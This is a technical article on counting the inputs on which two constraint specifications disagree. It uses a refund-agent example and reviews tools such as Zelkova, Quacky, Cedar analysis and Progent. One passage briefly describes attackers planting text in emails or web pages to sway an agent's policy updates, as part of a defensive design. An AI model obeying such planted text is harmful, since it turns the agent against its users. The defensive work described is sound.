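# Measuring how large the region of disagreement between two constraint specifications is

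## What the disagreement region is and what its size can tell

A constraint specification is a rule that classifies each proposed action as permitted or forbidden. Cloud providers have long used such rules to decide who may read or change a file, and companies have recently begun placing them between AI agents and the tools those agents call. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a commercial product in which a gateway intercepts each tool call, checks it against policies written in the Cedar language, and allows or blocks it.

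Many systems have two specifications that should agree, such as last month's version and this month's, or a written requirement and the code that should enforce it. They can look alike but differ on some inputs. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a small example. The written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule beneath it permits only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 meets the requirement and fails the rule. AWS's guide to writing policies in plain English describes a nearly identical rule as "less than $500", which matches the code.

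The disagreement region of two specifications is the set of inputs on which their verdicts differ. Software can often find one such input in a fraction of a second. Measuring the region means counting these inputs and finding out how often they will occur once the system is in use.

### Definitions

An input is everything the rule uses to evaluate one proposed action: the action, its parameters and the situation, all with definite values. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets the same condition for AI agents' actions. In its scheme, a plan with an open parameter cannot yet be evaluated against a policy, and changing the recipient or payload later creates a new candidate that needs a new decision. Similarly, a refund of $40 and a refund of $41 are two inputs, even if every sensible rule treats them alike.

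Let X be the set of valid inputs. A constraint specification is a function from X to the two verdicts, permitted and forbidden. Two specifications A and B then have two one-sided differences:

- A and not B: the inputs that A permits and B forbids ("A-only");
- B and not A: the inputs that B permits and A forbids ("B-only").

The disagreement region D is the union of the two. No input can lie in both, so their sizes add up:

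|D| = |A and not B| + |B and not A|

The uniform share is |D| / |X|, which counts every valid input equally. The deployment share weights inputs by the deployment distribution, the probabilities p(x) with which they occur in use. It is the sum of p(x) over all x in D, which is the chance that A and B differ on the next input.

The uniform share and the deployment share are equal if all inputs are equally likely, but they rarely are. A disagreement region can cover a tenth of the input space and never matter because nobody sends those inputs, or it can contain a single input that arrives every day. Calculating the uniform share requires only the two rules and the list of valid inputs, while the deployment share also requires knowing how often each input arrives.

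### The refund agent

One example will serve throughout: an AI agent that handles refunds for a shop. Before it pays, a specification checks four things:

- the amount, in whole dollars from 0 to 1023;
- the age of the order, from 0 to 255 days;
- whether the customer has a verified identity;
- whether a supervisor has approved the refund.

That makes 1,024 × 256 × 2 × 2 = 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs. The two specifications are:

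**A** permits a refund if the customer is verified and (a supervisor has approved or the amount is at most 500).

**B** permits a refund if (the customer is verified or the amount is at most 20) and (a supervisor has approved or (the amount is below 500 and the order is at most 90 days old)).

In plain terms, A allows refunds only to verified customers and requires a supervisor for any refund over $500. B relaxes the identity check for very small refunds but requires a supervisor for refunds of $500 or more and for any order older than 90 days. These limits are realistic. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes a rule that permits refunds under $500 and another that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order.

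With about a million inputs, a short program can try every one, and it gives these totals:

| Set of inputs | Size | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A permits | 390,400 | 37.23% |
| B permits | 314,931 | 30.03% |
| Both permit | 307,644 | 29.34% |
| A-only | 82,756 | 7.89% |
| B-only | 7,287 | 0.69% |
| Disagreement region | 90,043 | 8.59% |
| Both forbid | 650,889 | 62.07% |

The size of the disagreement region is the number of A-only inputs plus the number of B-only inputs. Subtracting the number of inputs B permits from the number A permits gives 390,400 − 314,931 = 75,469, which is too low by 14,574, or twice the number of B-only inputs. This is because the subtraction takes each B-only input away from the A-only count instead of adding it.

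Subtracting the totals also obscures the kind of change. B allows payouts on 7,287 inputs where A forbids them, all involving unverified customers, for whom A never allows a payout. B would look like a tightened version of A from the difference of 75,469 alone. In the extreme case, two specifications permit equally many inputs but have none in common, and the difference between their totals is zero.

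### What a yes/no comparison gives

Most tools that compare specifications do not count. They translate both rules into logic and hand the result to a solver, a program that decides whether a formula has a solution. A SAT solver works over true/false variables, and an SMT solver also handles numbers, strings and bit-vectors. Two questions are enough: does "A and not B" have a solution, and does "B and not A"? Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, set out the four possible outcomes, given here from B's side:

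| A and not B | B and not A | Verdict on B |
|---|---|---|
| no solution | no solution | equivalent to A |
| solution | no solution | stricter than A |
| no solution | solution | looser than A |
| solution | solution | incomparable with A |

When a solution exists, the solver can also return it as a concrete input, called a witness. Two witnesses prove that the refund specifications are incomparable. A verified customer who requests a $300 refund on a 120-day-old order, with no supervisor involved, gets it under A but not under B. An unverified customer who requests a $15 refund on an order from last week gets it under B but not under A.

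The idea is about twenty years old, and one of its early tools showed where two policies differ, not just whether they differ. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, which stores a policy as a decision diagram, a graph that tests one yes/no variable at a time and ends in a decision. To compare two policies, Margrave merges their diagrams into one whose end points each give the old decision and the new one. In the paper's example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy and carelessly gives them the rights of faculty. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that the new policy permits and the old one did not cover. Four of them concern external grades, which only faculty should assign, and an attentive administrator would spot the mistake there.

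A list of eight entries is easy to read. The same kind of list for the refund agent would run to 90,043 lines, though a diagram can merge many of them. Margrave was fast enough, computing the change in two milliseconds on the 50-variable policy of a working conference-management system.

Amazon later used the yes/no form in Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. It encodes a policy as everything that some "allow" statement grants, minus everything that a "deny" statement revokes. It then uses an SMT solver to check whether one policy implies the other. The answer is one of the four labels, or "unknown" if the solver runs out of time. In a sample of one million policy questions, 99% took less than 160 milliseconds.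 The paper lists showing users a witness as future work.

Their own example shows that a label doesn't measure how much more one policy allows than another. Policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and its answers. Policy Y lets everybody read the whole course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova correctly finds X less permissive than Y. Y opens the folder to the public, but Zelkova would return the same label if Y had only added one file for one teaching assistant.

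Cedar, the language behind AWS's agent gateway, has a similar tool. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example where the tool's label is useful. A developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing application into three simpler rules that seem equivalent. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because a general ban on private files now locks owners out of their own private photos. The output has the same form for agents. In AWS's example of an edited discount rule, the tool marks refunds "Equivalent" and bulk discounts "More permissive", but it doesn't show how many more orders now qualify.

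Progent, a research system for securing AI agents, makes this comparison while the agent is running (Shi, He and colleagues, *Progent*, 2025). A language model writes a policy for the user's task and proposes changes as new information comes in. An attacker can influence those proposals by planting text in an email or a web page, so an SMT solver checks each one. If the new policy allows only tool calls that the current policy already allows, the change is a "narrowing" and takes effect at once. Any other change is an "expansion" and needs approval.

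This check covers only one of the one-sided differences, the calls that the new policy allows but the old one does not. "Expansion" therefore includes both looser and incomparable policies. Replacing refund specification A with B would be an expansion because of the 7,287 B-only inputs, even though the change removes eleven times as many permissions as it adds. Switching from B to A would also be an expansion.

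This design is sensible for Progent's purpose because an attacker may need only one new permission. It also requires few approvals. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of policy updates needed approval on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. But whoever has to approve an expansion sees the same label whether it adds one email recipient or allows email to anyone.

### What it leaves out

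If two specifications are equivalent, the disagreement region is empty and both shares are zero, so that label fully determines the region's size. The other three labels show that a region exists and which of its sides are occupied, but not how large it is.

Suppose one edit to refund specification A changes "at most 500" to "below 500". This withdraws permission from 256 inputs: a verified customer, no approval, exactly $500, and any of 256 order ages. A second edit instead removes the amount clause, so that every refund needs a supervisor, and withdraws permission from 128,256 inputs. A yes/no comparison labels both edits "stricter", although the second affects 501 times as many inputs. The witness may not distinguish them either. A solver returns the first solution it finds, which need not be typical of the region, so it could return the same unapproved refund of exactly $500 for both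 edits.

Vatsa and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write 47 access policies from loose English descriptions and compared each one with a reference policy. Most were incomparable with their references, which showed that GPT-4 had got them wrong, but the researchers had to inspect the policies by hand to learn that they were too broad. The paper suggests counting the solutions of the two difference formulas instead of only checking whether any exist. If a generated policy allows a huge number of requests that the reference denies, and denies only a handful that the reference allows, the two counts show that it is too broad.

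### Out of what?

A count of 90,043 means little until it is divided by something, and there are at least three reasonable choices.

| Fraction | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Region ÷ all valid inputs | 8.59% | If every input were equally likely, how often would A and B differ? |
| A-only ÷ what A permits | 21.2% | If B replaced A, how much of what is now permitted would stop? |
| Both permit ÷ either permits | 0.774 | How far do the two permitted sets overlap? |

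The 8.59% is the uniform share, which counts inputs that both specifications forbid as agreement. In the refund example, these are 62% of all inputs and most of the agreement. Adding more such inputs lowers the uniform share even if the disputed refunds stay the same. Suppose the shop adds a third customer status, "blocked", and both specifications refuse blocked customers everything. The input space grows by half and the uniform share falls to 5.72%, although the disputed refunds are the same. The other two fractions do not change.

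Switching from A to B would block 21.2% of what A now lets the agent do. The share in the other direction is far smaller, as inputs that only B permits make up 2.3% of everything B permits. A shop worried about customer complaints would look at the 21.2%, and one worried about fraud would look at the 2.3%.

The 0.774 is the Jaccard similarity, a standard measure of overlap between two sets. It is the number of members they share divided by the number in at least one of them. The result is the same if A and B are swapped, so it suits comparing specifications when neither is the reference, such as drafts from two teams. It equals 1 when the specifications are equivalent and 0 when they permit nothing in common.

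Nadkarni, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Policy by Example*, use a measure based on the uniform share. Their system predicts a user's security decisions from earlier ones, and to do so it must judge how close a new situation is to those the user has already ruled on. It treats each situation as a Boolean function, meaning a formula over n true/false variables. For two such functions f and g the similarity is

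1 − #(f ⊕ g) / 2^n

where f ⊕ g is true when exactly one of the two is true, and # counts solutions. Applied to two constraint specifications over n true/false variables, with every combination valid, this is one minus the uniform share. The refund specifications score 0.914.

Nadkarni and colleagues could compute the measure easily because each of their situations is a set of tags that must all be present, such as "home" and "photo". If f has k₁ tags that g lacks, g has k₂ that f lacks, and k different tags appear in all, the similarity is 1 − (2^k₁ + 2^k₂ − 2) / 2^k. A document created at home and a photo taken at home then score 1 − (2 + 2 − 2)/8 = 0.75. The tag "document" alone and a document created at home also score 0.75, from 1 − (1 + 2 − 2)/4. If the user has allowed documents in general and denied photos from home, a document created at home is equally similar to the allowed case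 and the denied one. Such ties led Nadkarni and colleagues to let users give some tags more weight. They chose not to build on Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard similarity) because adding weights to it might have taken considerable re-engineering.

The similarity measure in *Policy by Example* counts inputs that both rules forbid as agreement. This was a reasonable choice for the paper's system, but it would be a poor default for comparing strict specifications. Suppose two rules over the refund agent's inputs each permit 1,000 inputs and have none in common. The measure gives them a similarity of 0.998 because both forbid nearly everything, while their Jaccard similarity is 0. Agents' policies tend to be strict in this way, since Cedar and Progent both block whatever no rule allows.

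The safest practice is to report four counts: the sizes of the two one-sided differences, the number of inputs both specifications permit, and the number of valid inputs. A reader can calculate any of the fractions from these counts, but not the deployment share, which depends on how often each kind of refund request comes in.

### Why counting is harder than finding a witness

A search for a witness can stop at the first success, and anyone can check the result by running both specifications on it. The class NP consists of yes/no questions whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly in this way, and it includes "is there a witness?" for formulas over true/false variables. Counting, also known as model counting or #SAT, has to account for every solution, and no single input is enough to show that the total is 90,043 and not 90,044. The counting versions of NP questions form the class #P (pronounced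 "sharp P"). *Model Counting in the Wild* (2024) recounts that Valiant showed in 1979 that model counting is #P-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in #P. A count also answers the yes/no question, since a witness exists exactly when the count is above zero, but counting may be much harder than finding out whether a witness exists. Toda proved in 1989 that one call to a perfect counter would be enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP and is thought to extend far beyond it. These results concern the worst case, and many practical formulas are much easier. *Algorithmic Aspects of Toda's Theorem* (2025) notes that exact counters now handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables and clauses.

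## Putting both specifications on the same input space

A program can count disagreements only if both specifications judge the same inputs. They rarely start out that way. One may be a Cedar policy and the other a page of a staff handbook, or both may be code that uses different names for the same field. Putting them on one input space takes five steps:

1. Fix a shared vocabulary.
2. State which inputs are valid.
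3. Write each specification as a formula over the vocabulary.
4. Form the two difference formulas.
5. Decide what to do with verdicts other than "permitted" and "forbidden".

Each step involves choices, and some of them change the final figure more than most edits to the rules would.

### A shared vocabulary

The vocabulary lists the fields that make up an input and the values each field can take. The refund agent's vocabulary has four fields. If a third specification also depended on the customer's country, the vocabulary would have to include that field, even though A and B don't depend on it.

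Even two pieces of code are hard to compare if they name things differently. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write access policies for 228 software projects on GitHub, and compared some of these with the developers' own policies. They ran the same requests through both versions only for policies written in the language Cedar. Both versions of a Cedar policy followed the project's schema, a file that declares the types of user and resource, their attributes and the possible actions. In the other two languages, OpenFGA and Rego, a generated policy could use different names from the developers' policy for the same things.

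The vocabulary also limits which disagreements can show up. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome et al., 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets band members download the tracks of a new album. If the schema gives each user a role such as "band member", the rule admits members of any band. If it links each track to an album, each album to a band and each band to its members, the rule can admit only members of this band. Under the role-based schema, no rule can distinguish this band's drummer from another band's, so no count could reveal a disagreement about them.

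AutoCedar, the system in that paper, has a language model propose the schema piece by piece, and a person or another model approves each piece. Of 316 requests drawn from three real requirements documents, AutoCedar's schemas could express 270, while schemas that the same language model wrote directly could express 253. Any later count leaves out the requests that a schema cannot express. A broader schema doesn't necessarily help. On the healthcare document, the directly written schema expressed more requests than AutoCedar's (189 against 181) because it used generic resources and broad actions, but its policy decided only 51 of the 189 correctly.

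### Valid inputs

A vocabulary usually allows combinations that cannot occur. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with Quacky, a tool that counts the requests a cloud policy allows. Quacky can add two kinds of validity constraint. The first requires action names to exist, so "s3:ListBucket" is valid and "s3:FooBar" is not. The second requires each action to fit its resource and each resource name to follow the provider's rules, such as the rule that a storage bucket's name must have between 3 and 63 characters.

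These constraints had a large effect on 41 real policies that users had posted on AWS forums. For policies on EC2, Amazon's virtual-machine service, the geometric mean of the number of allowed requests fell from about 2^1309 to 2^918. One policy that seemed to allow some requests turned out to allow none. The extra precision increased the average analysis time for an EC2 policy from under a second to ten seconds.

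Leaving out validity constraints can also hide a difference. Microsoft's Azure cloud has one role for ordinary logins to a virtual machine and another for administrator logins. Without validity constraints, Quacky counted 2^3096.01 requests for each role, because the counts included so many impossible requests that the difference did not show. With the constraints, it counted 2^1046.57 for the user role and 2^1047.57 for the administrator role, so the administrator role allows twice as many.

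A validity constraint can also be too strict. If developers exclude an input because they assume nobody would send it, the count will miss any disagreement on it, and an attacker may send it anyway. It is safer to exclude only inputs that the surrounding system rejects, such as a negative amount that the payment form refuses.

### The two difference formulas

For the refund agent, the formulas are short:

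valid: 0 ≤ amount ≤ 1023 and 0 ≤ age ≤ 255

A: verified and (approved or amount ≤ 500)

B: (verified or amount ≤ 20) and (approved or (amount < 500 and age ≤ 90))

The difference formulas are "valid and A and not B" and "valid and B and not A". Among valid inputs they simplify to:

A-only: verified, not approved, amount ≤ 500, and (amount = 500 or age > 90)

B-only: not verified, amount ≤ 20, and (approved or age ≤ 90)

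Both formulas have few enough solutions to count by hand. The A-only formula has 256 solutions at exactly $500 and 500 × 165 = 82,500 below $500, for a total of 82,756. The B-only formula has 21 × (256 + 91) = 7,287 solutions.

The validity constraint has to apply to each whole difference formula. Attaching it only to B gives "A and not (valid and B)", which includes every impossible input that A permits, such as a refund of minus $40 to a verified customer.

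Cloud policies need a longer encoding. An AWS policy is a list of statements that each allow or deny certain actions by certain users on certain resources, sometimes under conditions. Quacky encodes a statement as an "and" of these parts, where each part is an "or" over the listed values. It combines allow and deny statements the same way Zelkova does. It turns a wildcard into a regular expression, which is a pattern that describes a set of strings. It turns a condition on the user ID into two tests, one that the request has a user ID and one that the ID fits the pattern.

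Quacky also replaces action names with numbers, so that a long list of actions becomes a range such as "from 4066 to 4106". This cut the average time for EC2 policies from 129 seconds to 10. The model counter ABC then counts the solutions up to a string length that the user sets.

To compare two policies, Quacky counts both difference formulas. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quacky*, did this for pairs of Google Cloud roles:

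| Pair | First permits | Second permits | First only | Second only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User login, administrator login | 2^1190.44 | 2^1190.86 | 0 | 2^1188.86 |
| Object creator, object viewer | 2^1201.07 | 2^1202.07 | 2^1201.07 | 2^1202.07 |

The administrator role permits everything the user role permits and about a third more. The object viewer permits twice as many requests as the object creator, but each one-sided difference is as large as the whole role to the precision given. The two roles therefore have almost no requests in common, which can't be seen from the totals alone.

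The difference counts also show that policies labeled "looser" can vary widely in how many extra requests they allow. For the 2022 permissiveness study, Eiers and colleagues altered 29 AWS policies in 546 ways, for example by dropping a condition or replacing a list of actions with a wildcard. Many of the altered policies were looser than the originals. The average number of extra requests they allowed was about 50 for some of the originals and about 2^2379 for another.

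### Third verdicts, open cases and obligations

Some specifications have a third verdict, such as "ask a human". Suppose A returns "ask" instead of "forbidden" when a verified customer wants a refund of more than $500 and no supervisor has approved it. This affects 133,888 inputs, all of which B forbids. If "ask" counts as forbidden, the disagreement region stays at 90,043 inputs. If it counts as permitted or as a separate verdict, the region grows to 223,931 inputs, or 21.4% of the total.

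The right choice depends on what happens after the agent asks. "Ask" works much like "permitted" if staff approve nearly everything, and like "forbidden" if nobody is on duty and requests expire. When this is unclear, a three-by-three table of counts, with A's verdicts as rows and B's as columns, lets readers calculate the region's size either way.

A verdict can also be undefined because an input lacks a field that a rule reads. Mostofa and colleagues describe a bookstore application in which customers see premium offers after two years of membership, but the field for years of membership is optional. Cedar's validator rejects a rule that compares the field without first checking that it exists. If such a rule raises an error at runtime, Cedar skips it, so a "forbid" rule that fails does not block the request. The formula should give these inputs the verdict the deployed engine would give.

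Written requirements often leave cases open. AutoCedar represents this with two bounds: a floor, which contains the requests that a policy must allow, and a ceiling, which contains all the requests that it may allow. A policy is free to allow or deny anything between the two. If L is the floor, U the ceiling and P the set of requests that the policy permits, the definite disagreement between text and policy has size

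|L and not P| + |P and not U|

and a further |U and not L| requests are open. Treating open requests as forbidden would create disagreements that the text does not support.

An obligation on the agent needs different treatment. Suppose a new version of A adds that the agent *must* pay when a verified customer asks for at most $20 on an order no more than 14 days old. A already permits all these payments. If every input is a proposed payment, the old and new versions agree on every input and the region of disagreement is empty, even though the new version forbids the agent to refuse these requests.

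To capture this, the vocabulary needs an action field with the values "pay" and "refuse", which doubles the input space to 2,097,152. The old version permits every refusal, while the new one forbids 630 of them (21 amounts × 15 order ages × 2 approval states), so the region consists of those 630 inputs. Requiring an action means forbidding every alternative to it, including doing nothing, so the inputs must include those alternatives. A gateway that checks only tool calls cannot enforce such a rule, because a refusal doesn't produce a tool call.

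### How the input space sets the number

The same two refund specifications give very different figures on different input spaces:

| Input space | Valid inputs | Disagreement region | Uniform share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As defined | 1,048,576 | 90,043 | 8.59% |
| Amounts up to $65,535 | 67,108,864 | 90,043 | 0.13% |
| Amounts in cents, up to $1,023.99 | 104,857,600 | 8,944,603 | 8.53% |
| Only orders up to 90 days old | 372,736 | 3,913 | 1.05% |
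| Extra field with 200 countries | 209,715,200 | 18,008,600 | 8.59% |

Allowing larger amounts adds only inputs on which A and B agree, so the share of inputs on which they disagree falls 64-fold. If the shop's system cannot refund orders older than 90 days, most of the disagreement disappears. Including a field that neither rule uses, such as the country, multiplies the count of disagreements but doesn't change the share. A projected count leaves such fields out.

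Switching from whole dollars to cents multiplies the number of inputs in the region of disagreement by 99 but barely changes the region's share of all inputs. The share does change for disagreements about a boundary. For example, A permits unapproved refunds of exactly $500 to verified customers, and B forbids them. These refunds are 0.024% of all inputs in whole dollars and 0.00024% in cents.

Text fields have the strongest effect, because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Eiers and colleagues tested this on a policy that permits two actions on one fixed resource and on every resource whose name starts with "foo". They allowed 256 possible characters and raised the maximum length one step at a time. If n characters can follow "foo", the policy permits 2 × (1 + 256 + … + 256^n + 1) requests:

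| Maximum length | Free characters | Requests permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 17 | 1 | 516 |
| 18 | 2 | about 130,000 |
| 19 | 3 | about 34 million |
| 20 | 4 | about 8.6 billion |
| 21 | 5 | about 2.2 trillion |

The policy is the same in every row. An ordinary solver listing the solutions one by one already failed at length 18, where it had found 3,446 of them after 20 minutes.

Some ratios stay the same when the maximum length changes. The same paper models the policy behind the data breach at the bank Capital One, where an attacker gained a role with broad access to stored files. If names have up to 20 characters from an alphabet of 66, a policy that covers every resource allows reading about 2.50 × 10^36 more resources than one limited to the bucket "firewall". The limited policy covers about 1.05 × 10^20 more resources than one that names two files.

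Every file in the bucket has a name that starts with the nine characters "firewall/", so opening up all resources multiplies access by about 66^9, or 2.4 × 10^16, whatever the maximum length. The ratio for the comparison with two named files is not fixed, because each character added to the maximum length multiplies it by 66. A ratio between a wildcard and a fixed list therefore depends mostly on the chosen length, while a ratio between two wildcard rules can reflect the rules themselves.

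Counting only known resources or users avoids the problem. In another example from the paper, a bucket policy admits 8.39 × 10^10 user IDs out of 2.50 × 10^36 possible ones. Nearly all of them match one pattern, which has a fixed 14-character start and room for six more characters. Without that pattern, the policy admits only two fixed IDs. Eiers and colleagues note that an organisation can add its real user IDs as a constraint. If 12 of them match the pattern and the two fixed IDs exist, the policy admits 14 IDs, which an administrator can check by hand.

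The shorter count covers only today's users, but the wildcard will also admit anyone who gets a matching ID later. Both figures are worth reporting, one for existing resources and one for all possible names.

### The AWS support policy

The best-known Quacky example concerns a policy for the automated systems of AWS's support service. In December 2021 AWS extended it and by mistake included GetObject, the action that reads the contents of stored files. A bot detected the change and published it on GitHub, where users raised concerns, and AWS then removed the action. Eiers and colleagues counted the requests that simplified versions of the policy allow, with resource names of up to 100 characters:

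| Version | Actions | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 24 | 4.09 × 10^138 |
| After the change | 47 | 2.22 × 10^205 |
| After the fix, without GetObject | 46 | 1.78 × 10^205 |
| Without DescribeJob instead | 46 | 2.22 × 10^205 |

A yes/no comparison would show only that each of the two 46-action versions is stricter than the 47-action one. Request counts also show how much stricter each is. Removing GetObject eliminates a fifth of all requests, while removing DescribeJob leaves the first three digits of the count unchanged.

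This argument for counting is good, but weaker than it looks. The paper describes GetObject as raising permissiveness by almost an order of magnitude, but its figures give a factor of 1.25. The actions that AWS deliberately added and did not remove raised the count by a factor of about 4 × 10^66. Most of that increase probably comes from the length of names, since several of these actions apply to stored files, whose names can be much longer than bucket names. GetObject probably adds more to the count than DescribeJob for the same reason. Counting identified the dangerous action here, although the count includes no information about harm.

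### Rules about sequences of actions

Some rules concern the order of actions, such as "after paying a refund, the agent must write a log entry in the next step". For these rules, an input is a trace, or sequence of steps. Traces can go on forever, so if a rule of this kind can be satisfied, infinitely many traces normally satisfy it, and a count has to stop at some length k.

Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting*, use such counts to repair specifications that no system can satisfy. They work in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually". In one of their examples, a controller must eventually grant every request for a shared resource, but must grant nothing while the resource is unavailable. If the resource never becomes available, the controller cannot do both.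 Their tool, AuRUS, tries many changes to such a specification and prefers those that keep most of its behaviour. For an original S and a repair S′, it measures similarity as

½ × ( #(S and S′, k) / #(S, k) + #(S and S′, k) / #(S′, k) )

where #(S, k) is the number of traces of up to k steps that satisfy S. One fraction is the part of the original's behaviour that the repair keeps, and the other is the part of the repair's behaviour that the original already had. Traces that both forbid do not raise the score.

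The logging rule has the same form as an example in the paper and shows how the counting works. At each step the agent either pays or not and either logs or not, which makes four combinations. An automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it reads the trace, needs two states here: "no log entry due" and "log entry due". This matrix gives the number of allowed combinations that lead from one state to another:

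| From | To "none due" | To "entry due" |
|---|---|---|
| None due | 2 | 2 |
| Entry due | 1 | 1 |

Raising the matrix to the power k counts the paths of k steps. Starting with no entry due, there are 4 × 3^(k−1) permitted traces out of 4^k. If the other specification has no logging rule, the remaining traces are the disagreement region:

| k | Permitted traces | All traces | Uniform share of the region |
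|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 25% |
| 4 | 108 | 256 | 57.8% |
| 20 | 4.65 × 10^9 | 1.10 × 10^12 | 99.6% |

The same two specifications can appear to agree completely or to disagree almost everywhere, depending on the trace length k. A rule that applies at every step has more chances to fail in longer traces, whereas a rule about only the first step is violated by the same share of traces at every k. The length should be based on the system's real sessions, and reporting the share of disagreement at two or three lengths shows how much it depends on k. Brizzio and colleagues used k = 20 in their experiments.

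Their method also only estimates the count. LTL rules apply to infinite traces, which the exact count represents as a finite start followed by a loop that repeats forever. For the example above with k = 4, the exact count is 351, while the matrix gives 108. Brizzio and colleagues found that the estimate nearly always puts two formulas in the right order. That is enough to rank repairs, but the estimate is too rough for reporting a share.

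Rules with "eventually" cause another difficulty because no finite trace breaks them. A request that is still waiting after k steps might succeed at step k + 1. Replacing "eventually" with a deadline, such as "within five steps", makes it possible to count the traces that break the rule.

Current policy engines for agents often avoid traces. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, note that Cedar is stateless, so it judges each request without remembering earlier ones. A rule such as "do not retry after an error" works only if the input has a field that records whether an error has occurred. With such fields, the comparison is again an ordinary count with no k, but it cannot distinguish histories that give the fields the same values.

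### Specifications in ordinary language

Many specifications exist only as text, so a person or a language model must first translate them into formulas. The measured region then reflects both real disagreement between the texts and errors in the translations.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give an example of such an error. A company's finance managers can make payments only during business hours. Each invoice also needs approval, unless the manager sends the request over the corporate network. An easy mistake is to write the network exception as a separate rule, which also lets managers on that network make payments outside business hours. With four true/false fields (manager, business hours, approved invoice, corporate network) there are 16 inputs, and the faulty translation differs from a correct one on two of them. Comparing the two would give a uniform share of 12.5%, even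 though both translate the same text.

Errors like this are common. Zhou and colleagues gave language models 375 written requirements, each with a schema, and checked the resulting Cedar policies against floors, ceilings and similar tests. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar in 98% and 100% of cases but passed every test in only 34% and 31%. Smaller models trained for the task reached 47% and 48%. A policy that compiles is therefore weak evidence of a correct translation. Some failures may come from the written requirements, because another model wrote them from structured specifications and may have left out details.

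The success rate was higher in the AutoCedar study, which used a different set of 200 requirements. The language model GPT-6-Luna matched the reference policy in 66% of cases when it wrote the policy directly, and in 89% when AutoCedar first settled the meaning of each sentence. For example, the sentence "The producer may also download any track" in the musician's requirements could give producers a second way to qualify, or it could restrict downloads to band members who are also producers. AutoCedar makes such readings explicit, and it requests clarification when a text does not state whether its list of allowed cases is complete. The gap between 34% and 66% for direct translation suggests that error rates depend heavily on the requirements, so a rate from one study does not reliably predict the rate on another set of texts.

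The study mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4 wrote 47 cloud policies, shows how much the results depend on the wording of the descriptions. Vatsa and colleagues had a software engineer describe each reference policy twice, once loosely in English and once in a structured notation resembling a database query. The mostly incomparable policies came from the loose descriptions. When GPT-4 worked from the structured ones, its policies were more precise in most cases. The model and the reference policies were the same, so much of the region of disagreement measured for the loose descriptions came from what those descriptions left out. In a third test, GPT-4 wrote 100 policies from lists of requests to allow or deny, and these policies handled 84% of the listed requests correctly on average.

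A round trip from policy to text and back isolates translation error more directly. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked models to explain each of 587 AWS policies in words and then, in a fresh session, to rebuild the policy from the explanation alone. The two versions should mean the same, so any difference is an error in one of the two translations. Models without step-by-step reasoning produced an equivalent policy in 15% to 46% of cases, and reasoning models in 36% to 94%. The explanations hardly changed over the round trip, so comparing texts would have missed most of these errors.

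Agent instructions raise the same problem. Mondl and colleagues built a system that turns an agent's prompt, tool descriptions and written policies into Cedar. They tested it on a policy of 88 rules for agents that work with medical records. Earlier researchers had hand-coded 23 of the rules and, with their safeguards on, found no violations of those 23 in 300 logged runs. The Cedar policy would have blocked 167 of those runs.

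Mondl and colleagues attribute the gap to their policy's wider coverage, which is surely part of the explanation. However, the Cedar policy blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, and these were ordinary tasks, not attacks. Two of the rules triggered most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before each change. The agents in the logs may have broken these rules every time, or the translation may be too strict. The block rate doesn't show which is true, and the study did not measure whether agents could still complete their tasks. Some of the Cedar rules also came from the earlier researchers' code instead of the written policy, so the comparison isn't purely between text and code.

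### Separating translation error from real disagreement

One way to separate the two is to translate each text several times, independently, and compare the translations with each other as well as across the texts. Three averages are enough:

- W_A: the average number of inputs on which two translations of text A disagree;
- W_B: the same for text B;
- M: the average number of inputs on which a translation of A disagrees with a translation of B.

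W_A and W_B measure how unstable the translations are, and M is the raw disagreement between the texts. The useful figure is

M − (W_A + W_B) / 2

For each input x, let a(x) be the probability that a fresh translation of A permits it, and b(x) the same for B. Two translations of A disagree on x with probability 2a(1 − a), two translations of B with probability 2b(1 − b), and a translation of A disagrees with one of B with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third leaves (a − b)², so the figure above estimates the sum of (a(x) − b(x))² over all inputs. An input adds 1 to this sum if every translation of A permits it and every translation of B forbids it, and 0 if translations of A and B are equally likely to permit it.

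Suppose the two refund specifications are texts and each has three translations. One translation of A has "below 500" instead of "at most 500", and one translation of B exempts refunds of up to $20 from every check. Then W_A is 171, W_B is 4,620 and M is 89,958. The corrected figure is 87,562, about 97% of the measured region. If the corrected figure had been only a few thousand, the texts might well have agreed. The method takes more work than a single comparison because five translations of each text make 45 pairs, and each pair needs two counts.

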